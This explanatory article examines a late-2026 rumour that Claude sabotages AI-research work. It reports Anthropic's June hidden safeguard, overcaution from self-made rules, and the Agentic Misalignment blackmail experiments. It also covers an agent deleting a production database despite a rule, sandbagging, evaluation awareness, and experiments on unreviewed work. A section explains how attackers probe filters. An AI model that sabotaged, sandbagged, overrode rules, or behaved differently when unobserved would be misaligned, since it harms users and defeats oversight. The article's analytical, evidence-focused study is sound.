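Journalists also confused the documents. EconoTimes treated the June policy as current. Faisal called the excerpt "unverified", although it matched what Anthropic had published in June. Faisal's readers might have doubted that the hidden safeguard had ever existed.

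Faisal also mentioned that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than a week, dipped below their offer price of $83 on the day of Schirano's post. The post could not have affected that day's regular trading, because it went up at about 23:29 UTC, more than two hours after the New York market closed. That time comes from the post's ID number, in which X encodes the time of posting.

### Anthropic's replies and the headlines

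Edwin Arbus, who works on communications at Anthropic, answered Schirano on 25 November. "Hm, we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time," he wrote, and explained that the company had limited some skills, like kernel work, in Fable 5.2's training. He asked for details and invited Schirano to call him. The two continued in private, so the public never learned what had gone wrong with Schirano's work or whether they agreed on a cause.

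Two days later, after Astropulse's and Kozloski's posts, Arbus published a longer statement. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote. He acknowledged that Anthropic had used invisible safeguards on some language-model research during Fable 5's first two days, and called this a mistake. Since then, he said, these safeguards had either visibly blocked a request or passed it to another model with a notice. He added that people were sharing screenshots of an outdated system card. The limit in Fable 5.2 reduced what the model could do but did not secretly spoil anyone's work.

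Arbus thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", Anthropic's word for a model sticking too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. Anthropic had also seen this in its own work and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the new training limit. Arbus advised developers to have Claude list and remove such rules, and asked anyone affected to send the session ID, which Claude Code displays when the user types "/status".

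His denial was narrower than the accusations. By saying that the model "has not been trained to sabotage work", he denied the charge against the lab, but he did not rule out that the model sometimes works against a user's instructions, which overcaution, as Arbus described it, could cause. Kozloski could accept the whole statement and still say that Claude had removed a feature without telling his engineer. Pearl concluded that the dispute was largely about intent, because Anthropic had designed the interference in June but was now describing something more like a glitch.

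The press picked up the story mostly after this statement. MadRobot published its report on the morning of 28 November, and Pearl's article for Gizmodo followed that afternoon. TechCrunch also covered the dispute, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026) carried a Chinese version of TechCrunch's report on 29 November. The same day, *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) covered the story for French readers, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) covered it for Indian readers.

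Most of these headlines led with the denial. Journalists had to repeat the accusation to report the denial, so their coverage probably introduced the rumour to many people who don't follow AI developers on X. It also reminded them of the events of June. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) mentioned the removal of the undisclosed safeguards in its one-sentence summary.

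Arbus's words changed slightly as they spread. He wrote that "some reports" looked like overcaution, and Cornelißen's German summary changed this to "many reports". The accusation also grew. The Chinese headline on 虎嗅网 used a word for "poisoning", although the accusers mostly described slow code, weak results and ignored instructions.

Over the same weekend, developers began to test the claim. Xinya Du of the University of Texas at Dallas posted an experiment that seemed to support it. Another researcher then pointed out a flaw, and when Du corrected the experiment, most of the effect disappeared. Anthropic staff shared the correction.

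### What rumour research can explain

The best-known theory of rumour comes from the Second World War, when the US government worried about what civilians were telling each other. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i) and the ambiguity of the evidence about it (a):

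R ~ i × a

They multiplied the two instead of adding them because they thought both were necessary. If a subject doesn't matter to anyone, i is zero and no rumour spreads, however unclear the facts are. If everyone can see what happened, a is zero and people have nothing to speculate about.

This has had little support as a formula. Allport and Postman arrived at it by reasoning, without fitting it to measurements, and there are no agreed units for importance or ambiguity, so it can't predict how much rumour to expect. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow reviewed the evidence in *Psychology of Rumor Reconsidered* (1980) and later work. He found the results for importance inconsistent and gave more weight to anxiety. In his revised account, people spread rumours when they are uncertain and anxious, when the outcome affects them, and when they find the rumour believable.

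Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, also psychologists, put more emphasis on what people use rumours for. In *Rumor Psychology* (2007), they describe rumour as a way for a group to make sense of an unclear or threatening situation. They had earlier studied rumours on internet message boards, where people proposed explanations, asked for evidence, and argued over what to believe. The threads about Claude were similar. On Hacker News, some users accepted the accusation, while others replied that Claude and Codex make equally clumsy decisions once a task goes beyond what is well documented.

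A failed training run is hard to diagnose because it can have many causes and takes hours or days to repeat. Some of the faults in Astropulse's code have more than one possible explanation. Gradient accumulation is a standard technique for saving memory, and it always makes each step slower. His two instructions about text may also have conflicted. Stored copies of the converted captions go out of date if the part of the system that turns captions into numbers changes during training. If only later parts change, the copies stay valid and Claude had no good reason to leave them out. Anyone trying to determine which was the case would need the full code and instructions.

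Breunig, who runs a company called Cmpnd, says agents produce so many of these puzzles because they make many choices that the user never sees. Labs train them to work without constantly checking in. When Breunig ran unusual experiments, Claude would take an offhand remark as an instruction and change several variables in the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models. A developer who discovers such a change days later may well think someone has tampered with the work.

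Anxiety was probably high as well, because these developers were trusting a model with expensive training runs and more code than they could review. A refusal would have delayed them by a few minutes, but a fault they discovered after 24,000 steps could waste a whole run.

The rumour was believable because it had a true precedent in June, and Rosnow's account treats believability as a separate condition for a rumour's spread. Schirano didn't have to persuade people that a lab might do such a thing, because they could look up Anthropic's own description of the methods in the June system card. Allport and Postman's experiments suggest how the date got lost. They had one person describe a picture to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. People dropped most of the details, made the remaining ones more prominent, and bent the story towards what they expected. In November, "Anthropic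 hid limits on AI research for a short time in June" could easily shrink to "Anthropic hides limits on AI research".

Several accusers treated Claude's admissions as proof. Breunig objects that a model "will almost always apologize, even if it made a good choice", especially after a long and disappointing session, and suggests that readers test this by pretending to be angry after good work. The admissions still helped the rumour spread because they read like statements from an insider, and anyone could get one by asking Claude an accusing question, then post a screenshot.

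In Astropulse's case, Gemini Neon helped build the better model and then inspected the code of the worse one. Gemini saw the same files as Astropulse and had no information about Claude's purpose or Anthropic's policies, so the audit is less of a second opinion than it looks. An auditor asked to look for sabotage may also describe ordinary bad code as sabotage. Gemini's maker, Google, competes with Anthropic, although no one has produced evidence that this affected the audit.

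Schirano's skill, "DoNotSabotage", gave people a way to act on his explanation. A developer who builds or installs a tool with that name has already accepted his explanation. The tool also makes the belief harder to correct, because it sends the work to Astra and the developer no longer sees Claude succeed at it. If Astra then makes a mistake, the developer has no reason to call it sabotage.

In experiments on rumours that an organisation would close, Bordia, DiFonzo and a colleague found in 2000 that a denial worked better when people thought its source was honest. Anthropic's early denials about Claude Code in spring 2026 and its hidden safeguard in June had given developers reason to doubt its honesty. A suspicious developer could also read Arbus's phrase "at serving time" as a legalistic hedge, although it described a real technical difference. The writer on 虎嗅网 thought the technical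 explanation missed the point because the community was upset about how Anthropic had treated it.

Even so, Arbus's statement was better than a flat denial. He admitted the June policy, explained what had changed since, and offered to look at individual sessions. But in most cases only Anthropic could interpret the records people sent, so the offer was most useful to those who already trusted the company.

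### Who had good reason to believe it

For some developers, the rumour was close to the truth. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5.2's ability to optimise kernels and design language-model architectures. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a competing model, on benchmarks of AI development. An engineer who had heard that Fable was Anthropic's best public model and got disappointing kernels from it had good reason to think Anthropic had limited it. The engineer would have been wrong only in thinking the limit was secret, and only because the announcement was in a post that many customers never read.

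Developers whose work was close to the restricted area also had reason to be suspicious, because the classifier could flag it even when it was harmless. If their tool didn't display the notice, a disclosed fallback would have looked the same to them as a hidden safeguard.

People who had followed events in June had reason to find the claim more likely than they would have before. Anthropic's assurances in November were evidence against it. Faisal quotes the Opus 5.5 system card's statement that the company's blocking safeguards "do not covertly change model responses". Readers could reasonably give this assurance little weight, because in June the relevant exception had been on page 13 of another system card.

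A developer could also reasonably act on the rumour without believing it. If moving a training project to another model costs $100 and a spoiled run would cost $10,000, moving is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a spoiled run. Astropulse's decision to avoid Anthropic's models "until this is provably resolved" makes sense by this reasoning, even if Claude had only been careless with his code.

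The case was much weaker for people whose work did not involve building language models. Neither the June safeguard nor the November limit covered dating services or set theory. Astropulse's image models seem to fall under the traditional machine learning Anthropic said it had left alone, though he had to take Anthropic's word for which work it restricted. Kozloski had reason to think that Claude had disobeyed his engineer, but the screenshots of the Fable 5 card gave him no further reason to think that Anthropic had told it to.

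## What would count as evidence that a model sabotages work?

Most people who accused Claude in November 2026 could show that something had gone wrong with their work. To show that Claude had sabotaged it, they needed evidence that no other cause would have produced.

The word "sabotage" covers several behaviors that researchers distinguish. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) defines self-initiated sabotage as planting subtle errors that work against the user's stated goal, and sandbagging as deliberately performing below one's ability. It lists refusing harmless requests and taking risky actions without permission as separate failures, because a model can do either while trying to help.

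Tim Sweeney of Epic Games uses "sabotage" more broadly. According to KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), he replied to Anthropic's Edwin Arbus that a company commits sabotage when it silently makes its model worse at work that competes with its own business. By that definition, Anthropic's hidden safeguard in June was sabotage by the lab, which Anthropic's own public description is enough to establish. The accusation that the model itself sabotages work would need experiments to support it, as would any claim that the lab did the same again after June.

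### Five explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up the training of a small image model, and three days later the program is slow and the pictures are blurry. At least five explanations would fit these results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden safeguard: the lab weakens certain answers while the model is in use | Poor results on particular subjects, which may improve when the developer rewords the request | Equally poor results on subjects the lab has no reason to restrict |
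| Training-time limit: the lab held back a skill during training | A steady weakness in a narrow area, whatever the wording | Good results on the same task under another description |
| Overcaution: the model clings to rules it made for itself | Trouble that builds up during a long task and goes away in a fresh session; a rule in the model's notes | The same fault in the first minutes of a new session |
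| Ordinary error or unasked-for initiative | Similar faults in other subjects and from other labs' models; fewer faults with detailed instructions | Faults that appear only when the work has a certain purpose |
| Sabotage by the model | Worse work when the model knows the purpose or expects no review, on tasks it can otherwise do well; attempts to conceal the fault | Equal results whatever the model knows about the purpose |

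A developer can test the last row without deciding whether a language model has intentions. They only need to show that the model can do a task, does it worse when it learns what the result is for, and hides the difference. A hidden safeguard could produce part of this pattern, because a classifier also reads the project description. So a developer who found that the quality of Claude's work depends on what it is for would still have to work out whether the lab or the model was responsible.

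A model could in principle sabotage work. In the Agentic Misalignment experiments of 2025, researchers placed 16 models in simulated companies and gave them goals that conflicted with the company's, or threatened to replace them. The models often resorted to blackmail or espionage. *When does Claude sabotage code* applied this set-up to programming and found that models could sabotage code but probably weren't doing so in practice. These experiments put older models under contrived pressure, so they are a reason not to treat the chance of sabotage as zero, but they don't show how high it is in an ordinary session.

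### Rules and initiative

Overcaution arises on long tasks because an agent can keep only part of a session in view and works from its own notes and summaries. In a hypothetical case, a developer mentions on Monday that the machine is short on memory, and the agent notes "do not store converted captions". Its next summary omits the reason. On Tuesday the developer moves to a bigger machine, but the agent still reconverts every caption at every step and passes the rule to subagents that never saw Monday's remark. The developer never gave that order, so the program looks as though someone has crippled it.

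Astropulse, the developer of pixel-art tools, found a fault much like this one in his code, though nothing public shows that a leftover rule caused it. He or Anthropic could check by searching the session's notes for the rule, deleting it and running the task again. Arbus said some reports looked like overcaution but gave no count and published no such test. As of 27 November, Breunig had not seen anyone, including the accusers, release a full session record or a repeatable experiment.

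Breunig attributes the silent changes in his own experiments to the model's initiative. His best evidence is that they largely stopped after he wrote a skill telling Claude to base hypotheses on observations, hold the variables fixed and try one thing at a time. Advice on scientific method shouldn't stop a model that is trying to ruin the work. He had also seen the same fault in "abliterated" models, which have had their guardrails removed, so a safeguard can't explain it there.

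Breunig gives no counts, and his experience shows only that initiative can cause such faults on its own, not that it caused Schirano's or Astropulse's. He also suggests that the labs might overlook the problem because their engineers help decide what a model does by default, so short instructions work well for them. Someone doing unusual research has to spell out everything that differs from the default.

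*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examines coding agents that go on editing when the code needs no change. Each edit can look reasonable by itself, and the damage comes from the agent's failure to stop. A developer who finds twenty such edits a week later may suspect deliberate sabotage.

An agent acting on its own initiative can also do far more harm than anything the November accusers described. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an April 2026 report by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, that the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude, had deleted his company's entire production database in nine seconds. Despite a rule against destructive commands, the agent had decided on its own to "fix" a problem that way. The size of the damage is therefore weak evidence of motive. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*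 classes misbehaviour in a session as severe if it was flagrant, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. A deleted database would qualify on consequences alone, so a count of severe sessions can include cases that were not sabotage.

A model can also fail by giving up. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that according to Anthropic's own system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This would frustrate any researcher, but it fits the accusations poorly because Astropulse's training run went ahead and produced bad images. Quitting is also easy to see in the log, which contains no experiment, and it becomes deception only if the model then reports results it never had. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the model quit because of a training-time limit, because it was overcautious, or because stopping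 was sensible. It would help to know how often other models quit the same tests.

There is also evidence that the model does at least some machine-learning work well. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a strong result in Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task that involves training a small language model quickly. METR's summary isn't fully independent, because Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. But a model that sabotaged all machine-learning work would have done badly on this task.

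### Xinya Du's experiment

Xinya Du ran the most careful public test of the rumour, *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026). Du kept the model and the task the same and changed only what Claude Code learned about the use of its code. The first version covered 295 sessions with Claude Opus 5.5 and used three framings:

- the task alone
- the task, plus a statement that the code would become training data for a new model
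- the same statement, plus a warning that no human would review the output

Most sessions used KernelBench, a benchmark in which the agent rewrites part of a machine-learning program with its own GPU kernels. A session passed only if the kernel compiled, gave correct results on new random inputs and ran faster than the original in PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit. In the other 81 sessions, the agent had to find and fix a bug Du had planted in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models.

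On eight neural network designs, the pass rate fell from 0.92 with the task alone to 0.69 with the full framing, a relative drop of 25% that seemed to support the accusers. Du then repeated the test on 36 other designs, and the drop shrank to 7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 25% worse to 11% better, so the result was compatible with a large drop, no drop or a small improvement. KIberblick points out that the middle framing did worse than the full one in this larger run. If Claude had been sabotaging unreviewed work, the full framing should have done worst.

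The 20-minute limit Du set for each session may have caused much of the original drop. With the task alone, 5% of sessions hit the limit, compared with 39% with the full framing.

- Rise in sessions that ran out of time: 39 − 5 = 34 percentage points
- Fall in the pass rate: 92 − 69 = 23 percentage points
- Share of the extra timeouts that would have to fail to explain the whole drop: 23 ÷ 34 ≈ 68%

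Seven of the interrupted sessions had saved a kernel before time ran out, and five of those kernels passed. The other sessions may only have needed more time.

A later version of the study, *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026), supports this. It covers 855 sessions and includes a fourth framing, in which the code would still become training data but a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten kernels passed under every framing.

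The extra work was a more consistent finding. In the longer sessions, Claude took 25% more time and 22% more turns when it expected the code to become training data without review. When the staff engineer was involved, sessions were slightly shorter than with the task alone, though the difference could be due to chance. In the first nanoGPT runs, the average number of turns rose from 4.8 to 5.7, but the median time stayed at about a minute and a half and Claude found the same fix in every session.

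Du doubts that this is sandbagging because Claude did more work in the unreviewed sessions. Claude may have checked its code more thoroughly because nobody else would, which would also fit the shorter sessions under review, but Du leaves the cause open. The extra work is good evidence against slacking off. It is weaker evidence against sabotage, since hiding a fault might take longer than doing the job properly. The similar pass rates are better evidence against sabotage.

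Du's test could miss a model that holds back. KernelBench tasks are AI development however they are framed, so a model that always held back on kernels would do so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Du would have needed tasks unrelated to AI, and other models for comparison, to catch that. The pass mark is also low, since a kernel only has to beat PyTorch. If Claude could have made a program three times as fast but made it 10% faster, the session would still pass.

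Du deliberately picked architectures on which the pass rate could rise or fall, so the rates don't describe kernel work in general. In the later version of the nanoGPT task, Claude repaired the bug in all 162 sessions, so the results can't show whether one framing works better than another. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.8%.

Du also didn't test Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 doesn't have Fable 5.2's training-time limit, though it visibly falls back to Opus 5 for kernels on certain chips. A developer who had trouble with Fable 5.2 can't conclude much from another model's good results.

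Claude may also have realised that it was in an experiment, because the checking script in the first KernelBench run contained comments about the purpose of the study. The script was the same under every framing, but the comments could have affected Claude more under one framing than another. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's audits, which use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test and that this influences a real choice. The auditors found such signs in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Those audits use situations designed to expose bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary coding is probably different. According to cheema, Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes what the model does, so nobody knows how much to discount a good result.

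### How many sessions a comparison needs

Language models vary so much from run to run that a small comparison can easily mislead. Researchers at Shandong University ran five models through three harnesses, the programs that surround a model and turn it into a coding agent. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that rerunning an unchanged set-up changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available to an agent can also shift its score, by more than the few points that often separate the leading models.

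Astropulse compared one project built with Claude with one built with Gemini Neon, which gives one result on each side. A standard formula shows how many independent sessions each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

- A fall from 92% to 69%: 7.85 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0529 ≈ 43 sessions per group
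- A 7% relative fall, from 92% to 85.6%: 7.85 × 0.197 ÷ 0.00415 ≈ 370 sessions per group

Detecting the smaller effect takes almost nine times as many sessions, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Du's first version had 295 sessions in all, divided among three framings and two tasks, so it could not have settled whether a 7% fall was real.

Repeated sessions on the same architecture aren't independent. An agent that can write a good kernel for one architecture will probably do so again on the next attempt, so 43 sessions on eight architectures provide less evidence than 43 sessions on 43 architectures. This is one reason an effect found on eight architectures can shrink when tested on 36.

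A developer who suspects a problem can still learn something from a small experiment. KIberblick advises starting every run in a fresh session, changing only one thing, and recording results separately from time and cost, so that a timeout isn't mistaken for bad work. It also recommends running a neutral task alongside the suspicious one. In an invented example, Fable 5.2 succeeds at 80% of ordinary programming tasks and 60% of equally hard AI-development tasks, while another model scores 80% and 75%. Fable's rate drops by 20 points and the other model's by five, so about 15 points of the drop are specific to Fable.

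That would still not be evidence of sabotage, because Anthropic's announced training-time limit would produce the same result in the areas it covers. The developer could then give Fable the same AI tasks under a neutral description, such as calling a kernel an exercise in fast matrix arithmetic. If training had limited the skill, the success rate would stay near 60%. If it rose to 75%, Fable had the skill, and something had lowered its success rate when the tasks were described as AI work.

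### Why a confession proves little

Several accusers skipped such tests and asked Claude instead. A confession is useful evidence only if a model that sabotaged the work is much more likely to confess than one that didn't. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 1% chance that Claude sabotaged a project, and that it would apologise 95% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't.

- Guilty and apologises: 1% × 95% = 0.95%
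- Innocent and apologises: 99% × 90% = 89.1%
- Chance of guilt after an apology: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 89.1) ≈ 1.05%

The apology raises the estimate from 1% to about 1.05%, or from 10% to about 10.5%. Starting from 1%, it would take 85 independent apologies to reach even odds, and repeated apologies in one conversation aren't independent. A single finding that was 50 times as likely under sabotage as without it would raise 1% to about 34%.

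The 90% figure is invented, not measured in coding agents, but models do give in easily when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after a user asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Newer models are firmer on some questions. In the experiments for *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always stood by well-established facts under pressure, but on puzzles they gave in more often when the user's wrong answer took more clues to refute. An accusation about a hidden motive is very hard to refute, so models may give in to that too.

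When the behavior appears in a conversation also matters. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations, and 94% of the instances of excessive agreement came after the first reply. This fits Breunig's remark about apologies at the end of long sessions.

Breunig connects this to *XYEval*, a Google DeepMind study of how agents handle bad advice. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks with known solutions, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong file. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on a set of real software bugs fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT 5.5's fell from 80.5% to 64.0%. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 67.4% to 36.0% on command-line tasks, a relative fall of 46.7%. Telling the models to watch out for misleading suggestions helped only partly.

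The results from Wu and colleagues make it plausible that an agent would adopt a confident accusation of sabotage as it adopts a confident diagnosis. Their study did not cover confessions, however, and their agents could have checked the advice against the code, whereas a model accused of sabotage cannot test its own motives. The results also suggest that some projects may have been spoiled because the developer guessed wrong early on and the agent followed that guess.

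A model's confession would deserve more weight if models had special knowledge of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with 12 model set-ups from six labs, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure. It compared how often each model did these things in different situations with the rates the model predicted. The correlation between the two was 0.04, where 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell perfectly with the behaviour and 0 that they were no guide to it.

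The correlation rose to 0.24 when the researchers gave the models the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they gave them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models seemed to be drawing on general knowledge of AI assistants, and the frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. They predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. A model tends to understate its faults when asked neutrally and to admit them when an angry user accuses it, so a denial from Claude deserves as little trust as a confession. But Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions about behaviour, and a model explaining a past session can at least reread the record.

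Asking a model why it did something can also lead the developer to evidence. Breunig mentions Jesse Vincent, a developer who routinely asks models why they did something odd, because the answer often turns up a forgotten remark from hundreds of lines earlier. If Claude answers that it froze the text conditioning because of a particular note, the developer can look for the note and use it as evidence, without having to trust Claude's account of itself.

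### What a fair audit would look like

Asking another model to inspect the code avoids some of these problems, because the code can be checked and the second model, which didn't write it, has no reason to apologise for it. But if the prompt says that Claude wrote the code and that the owner suspects sabotage, it contains the same kind of suggestion that misled the agents in *XYEval*.

A blind comparison keeps the auditor's expectations from affecting the result. Someone other than the auditor collects pairs of programs written from the same instructions for the same task, one with Claude and one with another model. They remove names, comments and change history, shuffle each pair, and ask the auditor which program shows more signs of deliberate damage. If there is no difference, the auditor will pick Claude's program about half the time.

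- Claude's program picked in at least 8 of 10 pairs by luck: 56 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%
- In at least 9 of 10: 11 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

The organiser should also include some programs with faults that a person planted and some that experts consider sound. Without them, nobody can tell whether the auditor recognises sabotage or calls all clumsy code sabotage. The auditor might also recognise Claude's style, so the organiser could ask it to guess which model wrote each program, since guessing well would mean the comparison wasn't blind.

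Even nine out of ten would show only that Claude's code had more faults of a certain kind. To show sabotage, the organiser would also have to vary what Claude knew about the purpose of the work, as Du did. The grading should ignore what the agent says about its own success, a feature of Du's study that Zafar, who builds tools for coding agents at ClickHouse, admires. In Zafar's own software, a search that finds nothing can only return "not established", never "refuted". By the same rule, an audit that finds no sabotage does not prove that there was none.

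### Checking which model an API serves

Some developers have a simpler suspicion, that the lab has swapped or altered the model behind the name. Statisticians can test this without judging the quality of any answer. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected answers to the same prompts from an API and from a reference copy of the model, and asked whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their test compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the two:

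difference = similarity within the API's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the sets

In an invented example, a prompt has only two possible answers, and the similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and the API gives the first one 80% of the time. Two reference answers then match 50% of the time, two API answers match 68% of the time, and a reference answer and an API answer match 50% of the time. The difference between the two sets of answers is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both came from the same model, it would be zero apart from random variation.

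The best version of the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, with an average of only ten samples per prompt. The researchers then tried it on companies that rent out Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. A company may have compressed the model to save memory or used different settings, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean fraud or worse answers.

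Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has a reference copy of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A developer can compare a model's current answers with ones saved earlier, which would reveal a change made in between. The only other option is to compare answers from two services that offer the model, such as the lab's own API and a cloud company's, which would reveal a change made to just one of them.

A company that expects to be tested can also avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues examined providers that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise common test questions and answer those with the real model. Tests based on text alone did poorly against these tactics and against subtle changes. Log probabilities, which measure the likelihood the model assigned to each word fragment, gave better results, but many APIs don't return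 them. The team also looked at secure hardware that can certify which program is running, but the provider has to install it.

Later methods need fewer requests or are harder to spot. Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a test that uses ordinary-looking requests. It scores an answer from the API and ranks it among answers to the same prompt from an authentic copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank should come up about equally often over many prompts. Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, including two researchers from the Twitter shadowbanning study, showed in 2025 that log probabilities for a single word fragment can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. These checks cost little enough that a developer could run them every day.

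None of these tests would easily have caught Fable 5's hidden safeguard. It affected only about 0.03% of traffic, so 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of triggering it at least once. A single altered answer among 1,000 would not have stood out from the normal variation between answers. Requests about training large language models would have triggered the safeguard far more often, but it was present from release, so a tester would have had no earlier Fable 5 answers to compare.

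These tests are even less able to detect a limit added during training, because the API serves exactly the model the lab promised. To measure what Fable 5.2 lost, someone would need a version trained without the limit, and only Anthropic could have one. A model that had learned to sabotage certain projects would also pass the tests, because the API would serve the same promised weights every day and the answers would match the reference.

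## Does explaining a safeguard help attackers get around it?

Outside tests rarely reveal a well-hidden safeguard, so developers depend on the lab to tell them about it. Labs have a reason to stay quiet, because attackers read the same explanations as everyone else. Tax offices, banks and email providers gave this reason long before language models existed. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes how the US tax service scores returns to decide which ones to audit. The service keeps both the formula and each taxpayer's score secret, even from the taxpayer, because it thinks disclosure would help people cheat.

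### The case for secrecy

Criminals can pay underground services to test a malicious file against antivirus programs before they send it to anyone. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) mentions these services in an account of how Gmail defends itself. It advises defenders to give attackers as little feedback as possible, as late as possible, for example by avoiding detailed error codes. It also recommends limiting how often one person can try and combining several kinds of detector, so that an attack has to get past all of them at once. Banks hide how they detect card fraud and often change their methods, so what a thief learns goes out of date.

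A clear yes or no is worth a lot to someone who is searching. Suppose an attacker thinks that a filter follows one of 1,024 possible rules. If every test request brings a plain "blocked" or "allowed", ten well-chosen requests are enough, because each one halves the number of rules left (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Now suppose the lab sends an unmarked weaker answer instead of a refusal, and the attacker can guess whether the filter acted only 60% of the time. Information theory measures what each guess is worth in bits, where one bit is the value of a reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

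- Value of a clear answer: 1 bit
- Value of a guess that is right 60% of the time: 1 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.029 bits
- Tests needed to find the rule: at least 10 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 345

With these invented numbers, hiding the filter's decisions makes the attacker's search about 34 times as long. An attacker may also mistake the weaker answer for the model's best and stop trying, which could be the most valuable effect if the request was about a weapon.

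Visible blocks also show attackers when to change accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned. Attackers get no such signal when an account quietly starts getting worse answers. Secrecy can also save time before a release, which was part of Anthropic's reason for using it in June.

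### The case against

Cryptographers mostly reject the idea that security should depend on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but if it relies on a secret design and that design leaks, it has to replace the whole system. Experts can also find the flaws in a published design before an enemy does.

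Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to classifiers, because no part of a classifier works quite like a key. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who guesses nearly all of it correctly learns nothing from the near miss. Near misses do help against a classifier, because it tends to treat similar requests alike. A lab can still follow a weaker version of the principle by publishing the general design, as Anthropic has done for its classifiers, and keeping the weights private. The safeguard then has to hold up against attackers who know it is there.

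Secrecy also slows honest developers about as much as it slows attackers. Suppose a developer gets a poor answer and thinks it equally likely that a safeguard weakened it or that the model did badly. If each repeat of the request gives a clue that is right 60% of the time, one explanation has to lead by eight clues before the developer can be 95% sure of it. That takes about 37 repeats on average, whereas a notice would settle the question at once. Attackers have a reason to run hundreds of tests and can spread them over many accounts, but a developer with a deadline will run two or three and then fall back on a folk theory.

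Secrecy also keeps users from reporting a safeguard's mistakes. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018), posted a month earlier, seems to contradict the warning about feedback. It points out that users will want to know why a filter blocked something, especially when the filter was wrong, and recommends appeals to limit the damage from errors. Above each spam message, Gmail shows a red banner that explains the danger in simple terms. At the time, Gmail sent about 0.05% of good messages to the spam folder, where recipients could still find them.

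Gmail can follow both pieces of advice because its explanations go to the recipient, while the attacker is the sender. The separation isn't perfect, since a spammer can open a Gmail account and watch what arrives. Labs have no such separation, because whoever sends a request to a language model also receives the notice. The history of spam filtering gives less support to hidden AI safeguards than it first seems to, because email providers could withhold information from attackers without withholding it from their own users. A lab could partly separate the two groups by giving vetted customers fuller explanations than it gives anonymous accounts.

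Attackers can also abuse error reporting. Groups of spammers have reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, and Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The suggested remedy is to limit how much any one user's reports can influence the filter, which still lets honest users report errors.

### When knowing the rule helps

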